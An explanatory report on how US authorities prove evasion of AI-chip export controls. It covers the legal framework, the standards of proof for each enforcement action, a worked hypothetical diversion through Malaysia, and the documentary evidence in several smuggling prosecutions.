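# How governments prove that chip export controls have been evaded

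## What the chip controls forbid and what evasion means

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China. US officials argue that AI models trained on these chips could help a rival's armed forces and spies develop weapons and break into computer networks.

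Evading the controls means getting a controlled item to a forbidden destination or user without the licence, typically by lying about what the item is, where it is going or who will use it. A government that alleges evasion has to show that this happened. An advanced chip in a Chinese data centre is not enough proof, because the chip may have arrived lawfully or been made in a Chinese factory. If it was made in China, the government has to find out how the factory got its machines.

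### The goods and the enforcers

An AI chip goes through several companies before anyone can use it, and the US controls apply at nearly every stage. A designer such as Nvidia lays out the circuits with specialised software. A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, makes chips to other firms' designs by printing the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres, though the number no longer measures any one feature. The wafer is cut into rectangular pieces called dies, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. An AI chip package may hold several dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the package and feeds it data quickly. Most of the top chips for training AI models use HBM, but some other AI chips don't. Server makers then build the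 finished chips into the machines used in data centres.

The licence rules cover design software, chipmaking tools, HBM, finished chips and servers, and sort them by code. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the codes for advanced chips (3A090) and the computers that contain them (4A090) rest on performance thresholds. The main measure is "total processing performance", which multiplies the operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Two chips from the same maker can therefore look alike but have quite different legal status.

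The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. They form part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods with military uses. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which takes up matters where there is evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS has its own investigators, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of the immigration and customs service, also work on export crimes. BIS enforces controls on many goods besides chips. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 162 indictments in calendar 2025, and many of the convictions it lists involve firearms, aircraft parts and drones.

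### How US rules reach foreign companies

Most of the companies in the chip trade are not American, and much of the conduct that US officials complain about happens in Asia. US law can still cover that conduct because it applies to the item, wherever the item is. Goods "subject to the EAR" may need a licence when they leave the United States, when they move between two foreign countries (a reexport), and when they change hands inside one foreign country. If a US firm lawfully sells a server to a buyer in Malaysia, the server remains subject to the EAR when the buyer resells it.

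BIS relies on foreign direct product rules to control chips that have never been in the United States. These rules cover some foreign-made items because US technology, software or equipment went into making them. Holland & Knight (2024), another law firm, describes a test with two parts, both of which must be met. The "product scope" concerns what the item is and how it was made, and the other part concerns where it is going, what it is for or who will receive it. If a Taiwanese foundry uses American machines to make a processor for a Chinese designer that BIS has blacklisted, the foundry may need a US licence to deliver it, even though no American company is a party to the sale.

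The blacklist is the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom controlled exports need a licence. A listing usually covers every item subject to the EAR, including goods that other buyers could get without a licence, and BIS normally reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse them. *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the reasons BIS gave for one batch of additions. They included diverting US goods to Russia, supplying Chinese companies already on the list, and misleading officials during end-use checks, the visits that confirm where exported goods are. BIS may also list a company for work that breaks no US rule, so a listing does not in itself show that a company smuggled goods. Baker McKenzie records that one firm was listed for its alleged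 part in developing lithography, the technique that prints circuits on wafers, for advanced Chinese factories.

Whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on who owns the buyer. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed that since 17 November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. The ownership rule for the Entity List is less settled. BIS extended the list to affiliates of listed companies in September 2025 but suspended that change in November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The change was therefore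 in force for only a few weeks in the autumn of 2025, when a sale to an unlisted affiliate could need a licence because of its ties to a listed company.

### Acquiring chips and producing them

Officials and journalists often use "evasion" to mean two things. One is diversion, in which someone sends finished chips to a destination or user other than the one declared or licensed. The other is when a Chinese company makes chips with unlawfully supplied tools, software or foundry services.

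BIS's list of landmark cases includes both diversion and production cases. In a diversion case from March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. In a production case a month earlier, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a US toolmaker, for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. The $95 million penalty of July 2025 against Cadence, which sells chip design software, is roughly a production case too, although BIS was worried there about Chinese nuclear weapons, not AI processors.

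The production allegation is the easier one to get wrong, because a Chinese company can unveil an advanced processor of the kind the controls were meant to prevent without anyone having broken the rules. The factory may have bought its machines before the relevant rule took effect, or from countries with looser controls. BIS concedes in the same annual report that US and allied rules on chipmaking equipment do not match. Some of the machines may be Chinese. The factory may also have had a licence. According to BIS, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei, the Chinese technology group that designs AI chips. BIS published that figure to embarrass the previous administration, but it also means that a good deal of trade with the two most suspected companies was legal.

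Investigators can test the claim that China made an advanced chip by examining the chip, but this does not prove that anyone broke the rules. To prove a violation, they have to find the particular machine, software or wafer order that needed a licence and lacked one. Likewise, a toolmaker's unlawful sale does not prove that the buyer ever used the tool to produce a working AI processor.

A Chinese company's use of Nvidia chips to train a model does not by itself prove diversion. The company may have bought the chips under licence, or before the controls covered them. It may also have rented time on them in a foreign data centre, and BIS had no specific licence requirement for such rentals until November 2026.

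### The facts an allegation must establish

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends, as Morrison Foerster put it, on the classification of the item, the country of destination, the end user and the end use. Add the questions of who is responsible and what they knew, and a complete allegation comes to six facts:

1. Which item moved: the exact chip, server, machine, memory or software.
2. Whether US rules controlled that item on the date it moved.
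3. Where it really went, or who really used it and for what.
4. That the transaction needed a licence and had none.
5. Which person or company sent it, passed it on or arranged the deal.
6. What that person knew or intended.

The action the government takes determines how firmly it must prove each of them, and whether it must prove the last one at all.

Of the facts a government must prove, the missing licence is usually the easiest, because BIS issues the licences and can search its own files, though a defendant may argue that an exemption applied. The true destination is central to most diversion cases and harder to prove, because the paperwork is designed to hide it. State of mind is harder still. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, which covers people who deliberately avoided asking. Even so, a prosecutor may have no case against a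 freight company that handled a sealed crate with plausible documents.

In a production case, the controlled item is generally the etching machine or software licence used to make the Chinese chip, and the chip is at most a clue that such an item exists. Foundry services are the exception, because there the controlled item is the die that the foundry delivers. BIS made these cases easier to police in January 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that BIS told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below is a controlled data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise by one of a few set routes. A foundry that ships such a chip to an unknown designer can no longer rely on the designer's word for what it is.

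Ansari observes that the controls assume it is possible to check who is using a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Investigators therefore have to gather evidence of evasion from other sources.

### How the rules on China changed

The second fact on the list, the chip's control status on the relevant date, takes work to establish because the rules have changed almost every year, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening.

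The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and items for supercomputers. A year later it rewrote the chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023 and in force from 17 November. The rewrite covered more chips and chipmaking tools, and it applied to Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo, including China. On 2 December 2024 BIS issued rules aimed at chip production. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* lists two further foreign direct product rules, changes to the controls on chips and tools, and 140 additions to the Entity List.

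Nvidia had been selling China the H20, a processor it had designed to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too. BIS's annual report says the previous administration had left the chip "unlicensed and uncontrolled". That is a fair description of its legal status then, since an H20 that reached Shanghai in 2024 was an ordinary export.

The policy began to loosen in December 2025, when President Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a considerably stronger Nvidia chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. For chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS now reviews applications for China case by case instead of presuming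 denial. The conditions are that an independent US laboratory tests samples of each shipment, total sales of a product to China do not exceed half of its sales to US customers, and the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely. The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so an H200 that goes to Shenzhen from a warehouse in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, as does one bound for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

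The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tightened the controls again from 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". They don't need one if the buyer's ultimate headquarters are in the United States and the seller files certain reports. BIS also restricted the supply of chips to data centres in any country that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is an aggregate processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the H200 policy would reach it.

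The five-country requirement changes what a prosecutor has to prove. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so prosecutors have to show that the goods were really meant for China. If the same goods had been shipped to Malaysia without a licence on 1 December 2026, for a buyer without a US parent, the export would have been a violation regardless of where they went next.

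In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. For a year and a half, exporters had to work out which parts of the printed regulations still applied, and such confusion can help defendants. BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad because exporters had asked whether the older requirement for those companies was still in force.

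Whether an H200 entered China lawfully can depend on the date. Before January 2026 a Chinese company had almost no lawful way to import one, and licensed chips reached the mainland only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In the quarter that ended on 25 October Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, had not let them in. An investigator who finds an H200 in Shenzhen today cannot tell from the model alone whether it was smuggled, but the serial number, the date of sale and the name on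 the licence would settle the question.

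## How much proof each government action requires

The US government can act against suspected chip smuggling with far less proof than it needs for a criminal conviction. BIS can warn a seller on a suspicion, put a foreign company on the Entity List for "reasonable cause", and fine a company once the evidence makes a violation more likely than not. Only a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most of the wording of these standards comes from three texts. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* is the Entity List rule, BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings* covers charges, hearings and temporary bans, and the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, from the 2018 export control statute, defines the offences.

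| Government action | Test | Where the test comes from | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag guidance | "reasonable suspicion that a transaction will violate the EAR" | BIS, Part 732, Supplement 3 | The exporter must ask questions before it ships |
| "Is informed" letter | "unacceptable risk" of getting round the Entity List, or the Entity List test itself | BIS, 15 CFR 744.11(c) | The recipient needs a licence for the named customer, item or deal |
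| Unverified List | BIS "cannot verify the bona fides" of a foreign party | BIS, 15 CFR 744.15 | Exporters lose licence exceptions for that party |
| Entity List | "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party acts against US interests or may well do so | BIS, 15 CFR 744.11(b) | Every exporter needs a licence to supply that party |
| Charging letter | "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred | BIS, 15 CFR 766.3 | A civil case begins |
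| Temporary denial order | "necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation" | BIS, 15 CFR 766.24 | A ban on dealing in US-controlled goods for up to 180 days |
| Search warrant or indictment | Probable cause | US Constitution and case law | Agents may search, or a defendant must answer in court |
| Civil penalty after a hearing | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | U.S. Code, 50 USC 4819(c), and case law | A fine, loss of licences or a ban on exporting |
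| Conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that a person "willfully" committed the offence | U.S. Code, 50 USC 4819(b), and case law | Prison, a fine and forfeiture |

The table runs only roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, because the tests differ in what the government has to believe as well as in how sure it must be. "Reasonable cause to believe" and "reason to believe" probably require similar amounts of evidence, but BIS can list a company for posing a risk, while it can charge one only over a violation it thinks has already happened. BIS also doesn't have to take these actions in order, and can list a company and charge it in the same week.

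A hypothetical sale illustrates the differences. In spring 2026, a server maker in Texas agrees to sell 60 servers containing controlled AI chips, worth $20 million, to a two-year-old company in Johor, Malaysia. The buyer says the servers are for its own data centre. A Hong Kong company not named in the contract pays for them. At that date, the sale needs no licence, provided the buyer is what it claims to be.

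### Warnings and letters

The Texas firm has to act on a red flag before BIS has to. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller who sees no red flags has no duty to "go behind" a customer's word, but one who sees a red flag must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. BIS's general list of red flags includes a buyer who declines routine installation and a freight company named as the final destination. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 flags for AI chips, including a customer that never received advanced chips before October 2022 and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run them.

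Payment from Hong Kong is on neither list, but BIS says the lists are only illustrative. The payment is also directly relevant to a flag that BIS does name, a buyer whose ultimate parent the seller cannot identify. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster note, so if the payer turns out to own the buyer, the sale needs a licence even if the servers stay in Johor.

The Texas firm could resolve the flags by getting ownership records and visiting the data centre. If it can't explain them and ships anyway, BIS may later treat it as having known about a violation. BIS tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use, and it usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. It can also treat what a single employee knew as the company's knowledge.

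BIS can raise the flag itself. BIS (2024) describes three kinds of notice that require care but no licence:

- A "supplier list" letter names foreign parties that BIS links to diversion.
- A "Project Guardian" request asks a company to watch for a named party or an unusual inquiry, and to refuse or suspend the order.
- A "red flag" letter warns a seller that a customer may already have passed on the same type of goods unlawfully.

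BIS regards the last two as notice of a "high probability" of a violation, so if a company ships anyway, BIS already has much of its evidence that the company knew. Published guidance can have a similar effect on a whole industry. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, BIS published guidance that certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend processors, had probably involved violations of US rules. The firm interprets this as giving industry the same knowledge that BIS had.

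An "is informed" letter goes further and imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia, among others. One ground is an "unacceptable risk" that the customer is an agent, front or shell company for someone on the Entity List. The Hong Kong payment alone probably wouldn't be enough. But if BIS learned that the payer shared a director with a listed Chinese company, it could require the Texas firm to get a licence for any sale to the Johor buyer, without showing that any server had been diverted.

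### Putting a company on a list

Four months later a US official visits the data centre for an end-use check and finds no servers. BIS can now consider the Unverified List, which is for foreign parties whose legitimacy and reliability it has tried and failed to confirm. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* adds that the check must have failed for reasons outside the US government's control, as it did in the Johor case. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 32 Entities Added to Unverified List* gives an almost identical example, in which the recipient cannot produce the goods or adequate papers showing what became of them. The law firm also notes that BIS may use this list when it lacks the evidence for the Entity List. Exporters must get a signed statement from a listed party about the goods and their use before shipping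 it anything that needs no licence.

Missing servers are a reason to investigate but weak evidence of smuggling. The buyer may have moved them to another Malaysian site and kept poor records. BIS acknowledged in a 2013 rule that checks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the party's cooperation. To put the buyer on the Entity List, BIS would want a specific fact about the buyer's conduct or the risk it poses.

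To add a company to the Entity List, BIS needs "specific and articulable facts", a requirement introduced by BIS (2008) that rules out acting on a hunch alone. BIS gives false information during an end-use check as one example of grounds for listing, which would cover a buyer that directs an official to a second address that turns out to be a furniture shop. BIS can also list a company that "poses a significant risk" of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. That risk may come from something the company cannot control, such as a host government that keeps blocking inspections. BIS can also list an address that presents a high risk of diversion, which affects any company using it.

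A committee of government departments makes the decision. According to BIS's *Procedures for End-User Review Committee Entity List and 'Military End User' (MEU)*, its members are Commerce (the chair), State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. They normally vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal. A majority can add a company, but removal takes a unanimous vote. If the Treasury is absent, three departments can list the Johor buyer over the fourth's objection, and any one of the four can then block its removal. A department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the President.

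The committee cannot list the Texas firm because the rule excludes US persons. The government has to use other means against an American seller, and most of them require it to identify a violation.

### Charges and temporary bans

To charge the buyer, BIS still needs evidence of where the servers went. Suppose a freight agent now hands over an air waybill showing 60 crates of the right weight leaving Kuala Lumpur for Hong Kong two weeks after the delivery to Johor. That gives BIS reason to believe that the buyer reexported controlled servers without a licence. It can then issue a charging letter, without a judge's approval, setting out the essential facts and the rules at issue.

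If the case looked less serious, BIS could send a warning letter, which requires only a judgement that a violation "may have occurred". It could also show the buyer a proposed charging letter and negotiate. Many civil cases settle, some before BIS formally brings a charge, so a published penalty does not necessarily mean that a judge has weighed the evidence.

A company has 30 days to reply to a charging letter. If it doesn't reply, the judge must, at BIS's request, "find the facts to be as alleged". Shell companies in smuggling cases have little reason to hire a lawyer in Washington, so a final order against one may rest only on BIS's unopposed account.

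A temporary denial order is meant to stop the next shipment. The Assistant Secretary who heads export enforcement at BIS can sign one without hearing the other side, and can renew it repeatedly. BIS has to show that a violation is "imminent", but under the rule a violation may be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood", so BIS doesn't need to know when it will happen. It can cite past conduct that was deliberate or covert and likely to recur, rather than technical or negligent.

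One waybill is weak evidence for that. BIS has a much stronger case if the Johor company has since ordered another 100 servers from a second US maker under a different trading name. BIS can extend the order to related companies, which might include the Hong Kong payer if BIS can show the business connection.

### Searches, seizures and indictments

So far the evidence concerns the buyer. Investigators will want the Texas firm's files to find out what it knew. Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department can subpoena records, inspect and seize goods, run undercover operations and carry out warrants. A subpoena requires little more than a relevant question. For a search warrant, the Constitution requires probable cause, meaning facts that create a fair probability that agents will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. Customs officers can open outbound cargo without a warrant,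 but they too need probable cause to seize it as an unlawful export.

Investigators can probably get a warrant to search a sales manager's work phone if a former employee tells them that the manager used it to discuss "the Shenzhen site" with the buyer, and asked colleagues to keep the name out of the export file.

A grand jury also needs only probable cause to indict someone, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". A company that loses a contested civil hearing has therefore had more proved against it than a person who has only been indicted, even though a criminal charge sounds more serious than a civil fine.

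### Civil penalties without fault

If the buyer contests the charge, an administrative law judge hears the case. Congress requires these hearings to follow the general law on formal agency hearings, and the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that this law requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence. BIS therefore has to show only that the charge is more likely true than not. It can also use evidence more freely than a prosecutor could, because its regulations provide that "the rules of evidence prevailing in courts of law do not apply". The judge admits any evidence that is relevant and not unduly repetitious, then decides how much weight to give it. A sworn statement from the freight agent might therefore be enough, even if he never testifies in person.

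The waybill leaves some doubt about what was in the crates. If a maintenance log also shows that someone in Shenzhen tried to register ten of the missing serial numbers for repairs, BIS probably has enough proof.

BIS doesn't have to show the buyer meant to break the law, or even knew it was doing so. The criminal clause of the statute applies to a person who acts "willfully", while the civil clause applies to "each violation" and mentions no state of mind. A buyer who believed servers could go to Hong Kong without a licence is still liable under the civil clause.

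Some civil offences, however, require knowledge. It is unlawful to buy, sell, finance or forward controlled goods "with knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is coming, so a bank or freight company that handled the deal innocently has not committed that offence. What BIS must prove against the Texas seller depends on who owns the buyer. If the Johor company has a Chinese parent, the original export needed a licence, and BIS can penalise the seller for not having one even if the seller never discovered the parent. If the buyer really is Malaysian and the seller believed the story about the data centre, the unlawful step was the buyer's reexport, and BIS would in practice have to show that the seller knew the reexport was coming. Under the November 2026 rule for Malaysia, BIS could penalise the seller without proving who owns the buyer or what the seller knew.

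The maximum civil fine for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute sets the fixed sum at $300,000, which inflation adjustments had raised to $364,992 by 2024. On a $20 million chip sale, the maximum is $40 million. BIS can also revoke a company's licences and ban it from exporting.

BIS does consider fault when it sets the amount of the penalty. Under its settlement guidelines, it starts from the figures below, calculated here for the $20 million sale, and then adjusts them for factors such as concealment, cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme.

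| | Company reported itself | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |
| "Egregious" case | Up to $20 million | Up to $40 million |

Whether a case is "egregious" depends mainly on how willful or reckless the company was, what its managers knew and how much harm the export could do. A company can be liable without being at fault, but BIS says it can often respond to simple carelessness with a warning letter or no action.

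### What counts as knowledge

The EAR definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability", which BIS can infer if a person consciously disregarded facts they had or deliberately avoided learning others. BIS does not need to show that anyone at the Texas firm read a message saying the goods were going to China. It could build a case from the Hong Kong payment, the new customer, a refused site visit and the lack of follow-up.

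Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024), by the lawyer Michael Huneke, traces the definition to 1996 and compares it with the US law against bribing foreign officials. Under that law, the same definition lets the authorities punish companies that ignore the risk that an agent will pass their money on as a bribe, even if they don't know for certain that it will. Huneke cites a $5.8 million settlement in August 2024, over goods with possible uses in drones, as a case in which BIS applied the definition to exports.

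It is unclear how high the probability has to be. BIS gives no percentage, and Huneke says the standard "isn't scientific", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say*. The same article mentions a December 2024 Senate report that criticised BIS for never having imposed significant penalties on companies that knew a violation was highly probable. BIS has since imposed much larger penalties on Cadence and Applied Materials, but it negotiated them, and an agency that negotiates penalties can develop a standard for years without a court ruling on its limits. A seller has a decent defence if it asked about each red flag and kept plausible answers on file, but a poor one if it ignored a red flag letter.

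### Willfulness and conviction

Willfulness differs from knowledge in that it concerns the law rather than the facts of a deal. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that a person acts willfully if he knows his conduct is unlawful, even if he can't name the law he is breaking. Courts have taken a similar approach to export crimes. Suppose the Texas sales manager knew the servers were bound for Shenzhen but honestly thought this model was exempt. He had knowledge, and BIS could penalise his employer, but a jury that believed him should acquit him of willfully breaking the export rules.

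For this reason prosecutors look for signs of concealment. Suppose the search of his phone turned up a message telling the buyer, "We'll never get a licence for China, so keep Malaysia on the forms." That message would be evidence about the destination, the licence and the manager's state of mind. Without it, the government might have a strong civil case but no criminal case.

The prosecution must then prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, including that the servers were of a controlled type. It might not have to prove that they arrived in China, because the statute also punishes anyone who willfully attempts or conspires to break the rules. A jury can therefore convict on the agreement to smuggle even if investigators never trace the goods. In practice, the court also needs a defendant. The manager lives in Texas, but the people behind the Hong Kong payment may be out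 of reach.

A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The fine is much smaller than the possible civil penalty of $40 million for the same sale, but a convicted person also forfeits the goods and any property traceable to the gross proceeds, which could mean most of the $20 million. BIS can also bar him from exporting for up to ten years.

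### Whether listing punishes on suspicion

The Johor company could lose its access to US technology at the furniture-shop stage, well before anyone had proved that it broke the law. In its 2025 guidance on AI chips, BIS warned that foreign companies could be added to the Entity List for training AI models on behalf of Chinese firms if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs".

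Lawyers for exporters objected to the policy. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) argues that it "threatens to punish" parties who lacked the required knowledge or committed no formal violation. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* calls it in effect a "secondary sanction", a penalty the United States imposes on foreigners for dealings outside its direct jurisdiction.

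The argument for a lower standard of proof is that listing is preventive. A listed company pays no fine, and the committee makes no finding of guilt. The rule uses the term "prior review", which means that BIS looks at a sale before it happens. If BIS had to wait for a preponderance of the evidence, the goods would usually be gone before it could review the sale. In the example, the shared director became known months before anyone could show where the servers were.

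That is a good argument for acting early, and it largely justifies an "is informed" letter, which concerns one seller and one customer. It is less convincing for the Entity List, where the presumption of denial means that "prior review" often amounts to a ban. An honest Malaysian company whose manager stole the servers and lied to the inspector could suffer much the same commercial damage as a company set up to smuggle them. An American company accused over the same shipment would be entitled to notice and a hearing before BIS could fine it.

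The low threshold for listing a company is easier to defend than the high one for removing it. BIS has to act quickly on incomplete evidence to stop a shipment, and some of its suspicions will be wrong. There is less hurry once the shipment is stopped, yet a single department can then keep the company on the list.

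## Documents, payments and messages in smuggling prosecutions

Once a server has reached China, US agents can't inspect it. To convict the people who sent it, prosecutors reconstruct its journey from records created by suppliers, banks, freight companies and the defendants. They use shipping papers to establish what the exporter declared, bank transfers to find out who paid, company registrations to check whether the buyer was a real business, and seized phones to learn what the defendants knew.

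Five US cases illustrate the method. All concern graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, or servers that contain them. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but much of the evidence still consists only of prosecutors' allegations.

- In Los Angeles, agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they used their company, ALX Solutions, to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs to China without a licence. A Chinese national living in the area, very probably one of the two, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2026, as Clough (2026) reported in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*. The sentence in June was a year and a day in prison, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026).
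- In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, concerned at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Prosecutors described Hsu's as the first conviction for smuggling AI technology, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). They have also charged two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, with conspiracy. Hsu's plea proves nothing against either of them.
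- In Tampa, a grand jury indicted Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen in November 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports or attempted exports through a front company called Janford Realtor. A Tampa man who used the fake real estate office pleaded guilty to export violations in December 2026, as Axelbank (2026) reported in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*.
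- In Atlanta, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in March 2026 with conspiring to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* sets out accusations, not findings, and both of the orders it describes fell through.
- In Los Angeles again, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a company called Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) gives the alleged value of the servers he sent to China. His case, too, consists of allegations.

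### What the exporter declared

An exporter's paperwork describes the goods and names the recipient. Investigators look for mismatches between it and another record of the same goods, such as the supplier's invoice. Prosecutors traced a December 2024 shipment by ALX, and at least 20 earlier ones, to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX had declared the cargo as ordinary video cards that needed no licence, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China’s AI Factories*. But the December shipment contained GPUs that needed a licence for export to China, and neither ALX nor its owners had ever applied for one.

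According to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), Hsu bought his chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". "Adapter modules" is hard to defend, but "computer servers" could be literally true of machines containing H100s, so that label is vague but not necessarily a lie.

Relabelling is better evidence of intent than a wrong product code, which a clerk can enter by mistake. According to the complaint against Gong, workers at several US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with labels for SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist, and the export papers then described the goods as generic computer parts. If prosecutors can prove this, they will have shown that someone meant to deceive customs. They will still have to connect the deception to Gong, and they allege that the workers prepared the goods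 at his direction.

In Lui's case the packing list was apparently accurate. MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes an order for 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, that went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in early 2024. The list indicated that the servers contained GPUs that could not go to China without a licence. Prosecutors say Lui and others gave US manufacturers false documents that named acceptable users and destinations.

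An accurate packing list can help to prove knowledge, because anyone who read it would have learned of the restriction, but this one does little to prove diversion because it covered only the journey to Malaysia. As evidence of the onward journey, prosecutors cite a March 2024 email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Smuggling cases seldom produce such direct evidence. But Lui didn't write the email, so a jury would also want evidence that he knew of the plan when he placed the order.

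A signed certificate ties any false statement in it to a named person, who can't easily blame a freight agent for it. Prosecutors say that in October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company, and that 600 of them contained a controlled chip. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers were not going to China. Six months later he allegedly signed another certificate, for 500 more servers, naming a second Thai company as the end user.

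### Who paid

The customer named in the paperwork normally pays the bill. According to the Justice Department, ALX received no payments from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting, but it received many from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

The lack of payments from ALX's named recipients is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were freight companies, which move goods for a fee and would not normally buy them. The payments from Hong Kong and China are stronger evidence, because they suggest where the real customers were. A defence lawyer could reply that a Chinese company was equipping its own data centre in Malaysia. That might explain an early shipment, but such a sale has also needed a licence since November 2023, so for later shipments this defence would admit a different violation.

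The sums were larger in Houston, where prosecutors say Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. That is about a third of the chips' stated value. The rest may have come by other routes, or the buyers may not have paid for everything.

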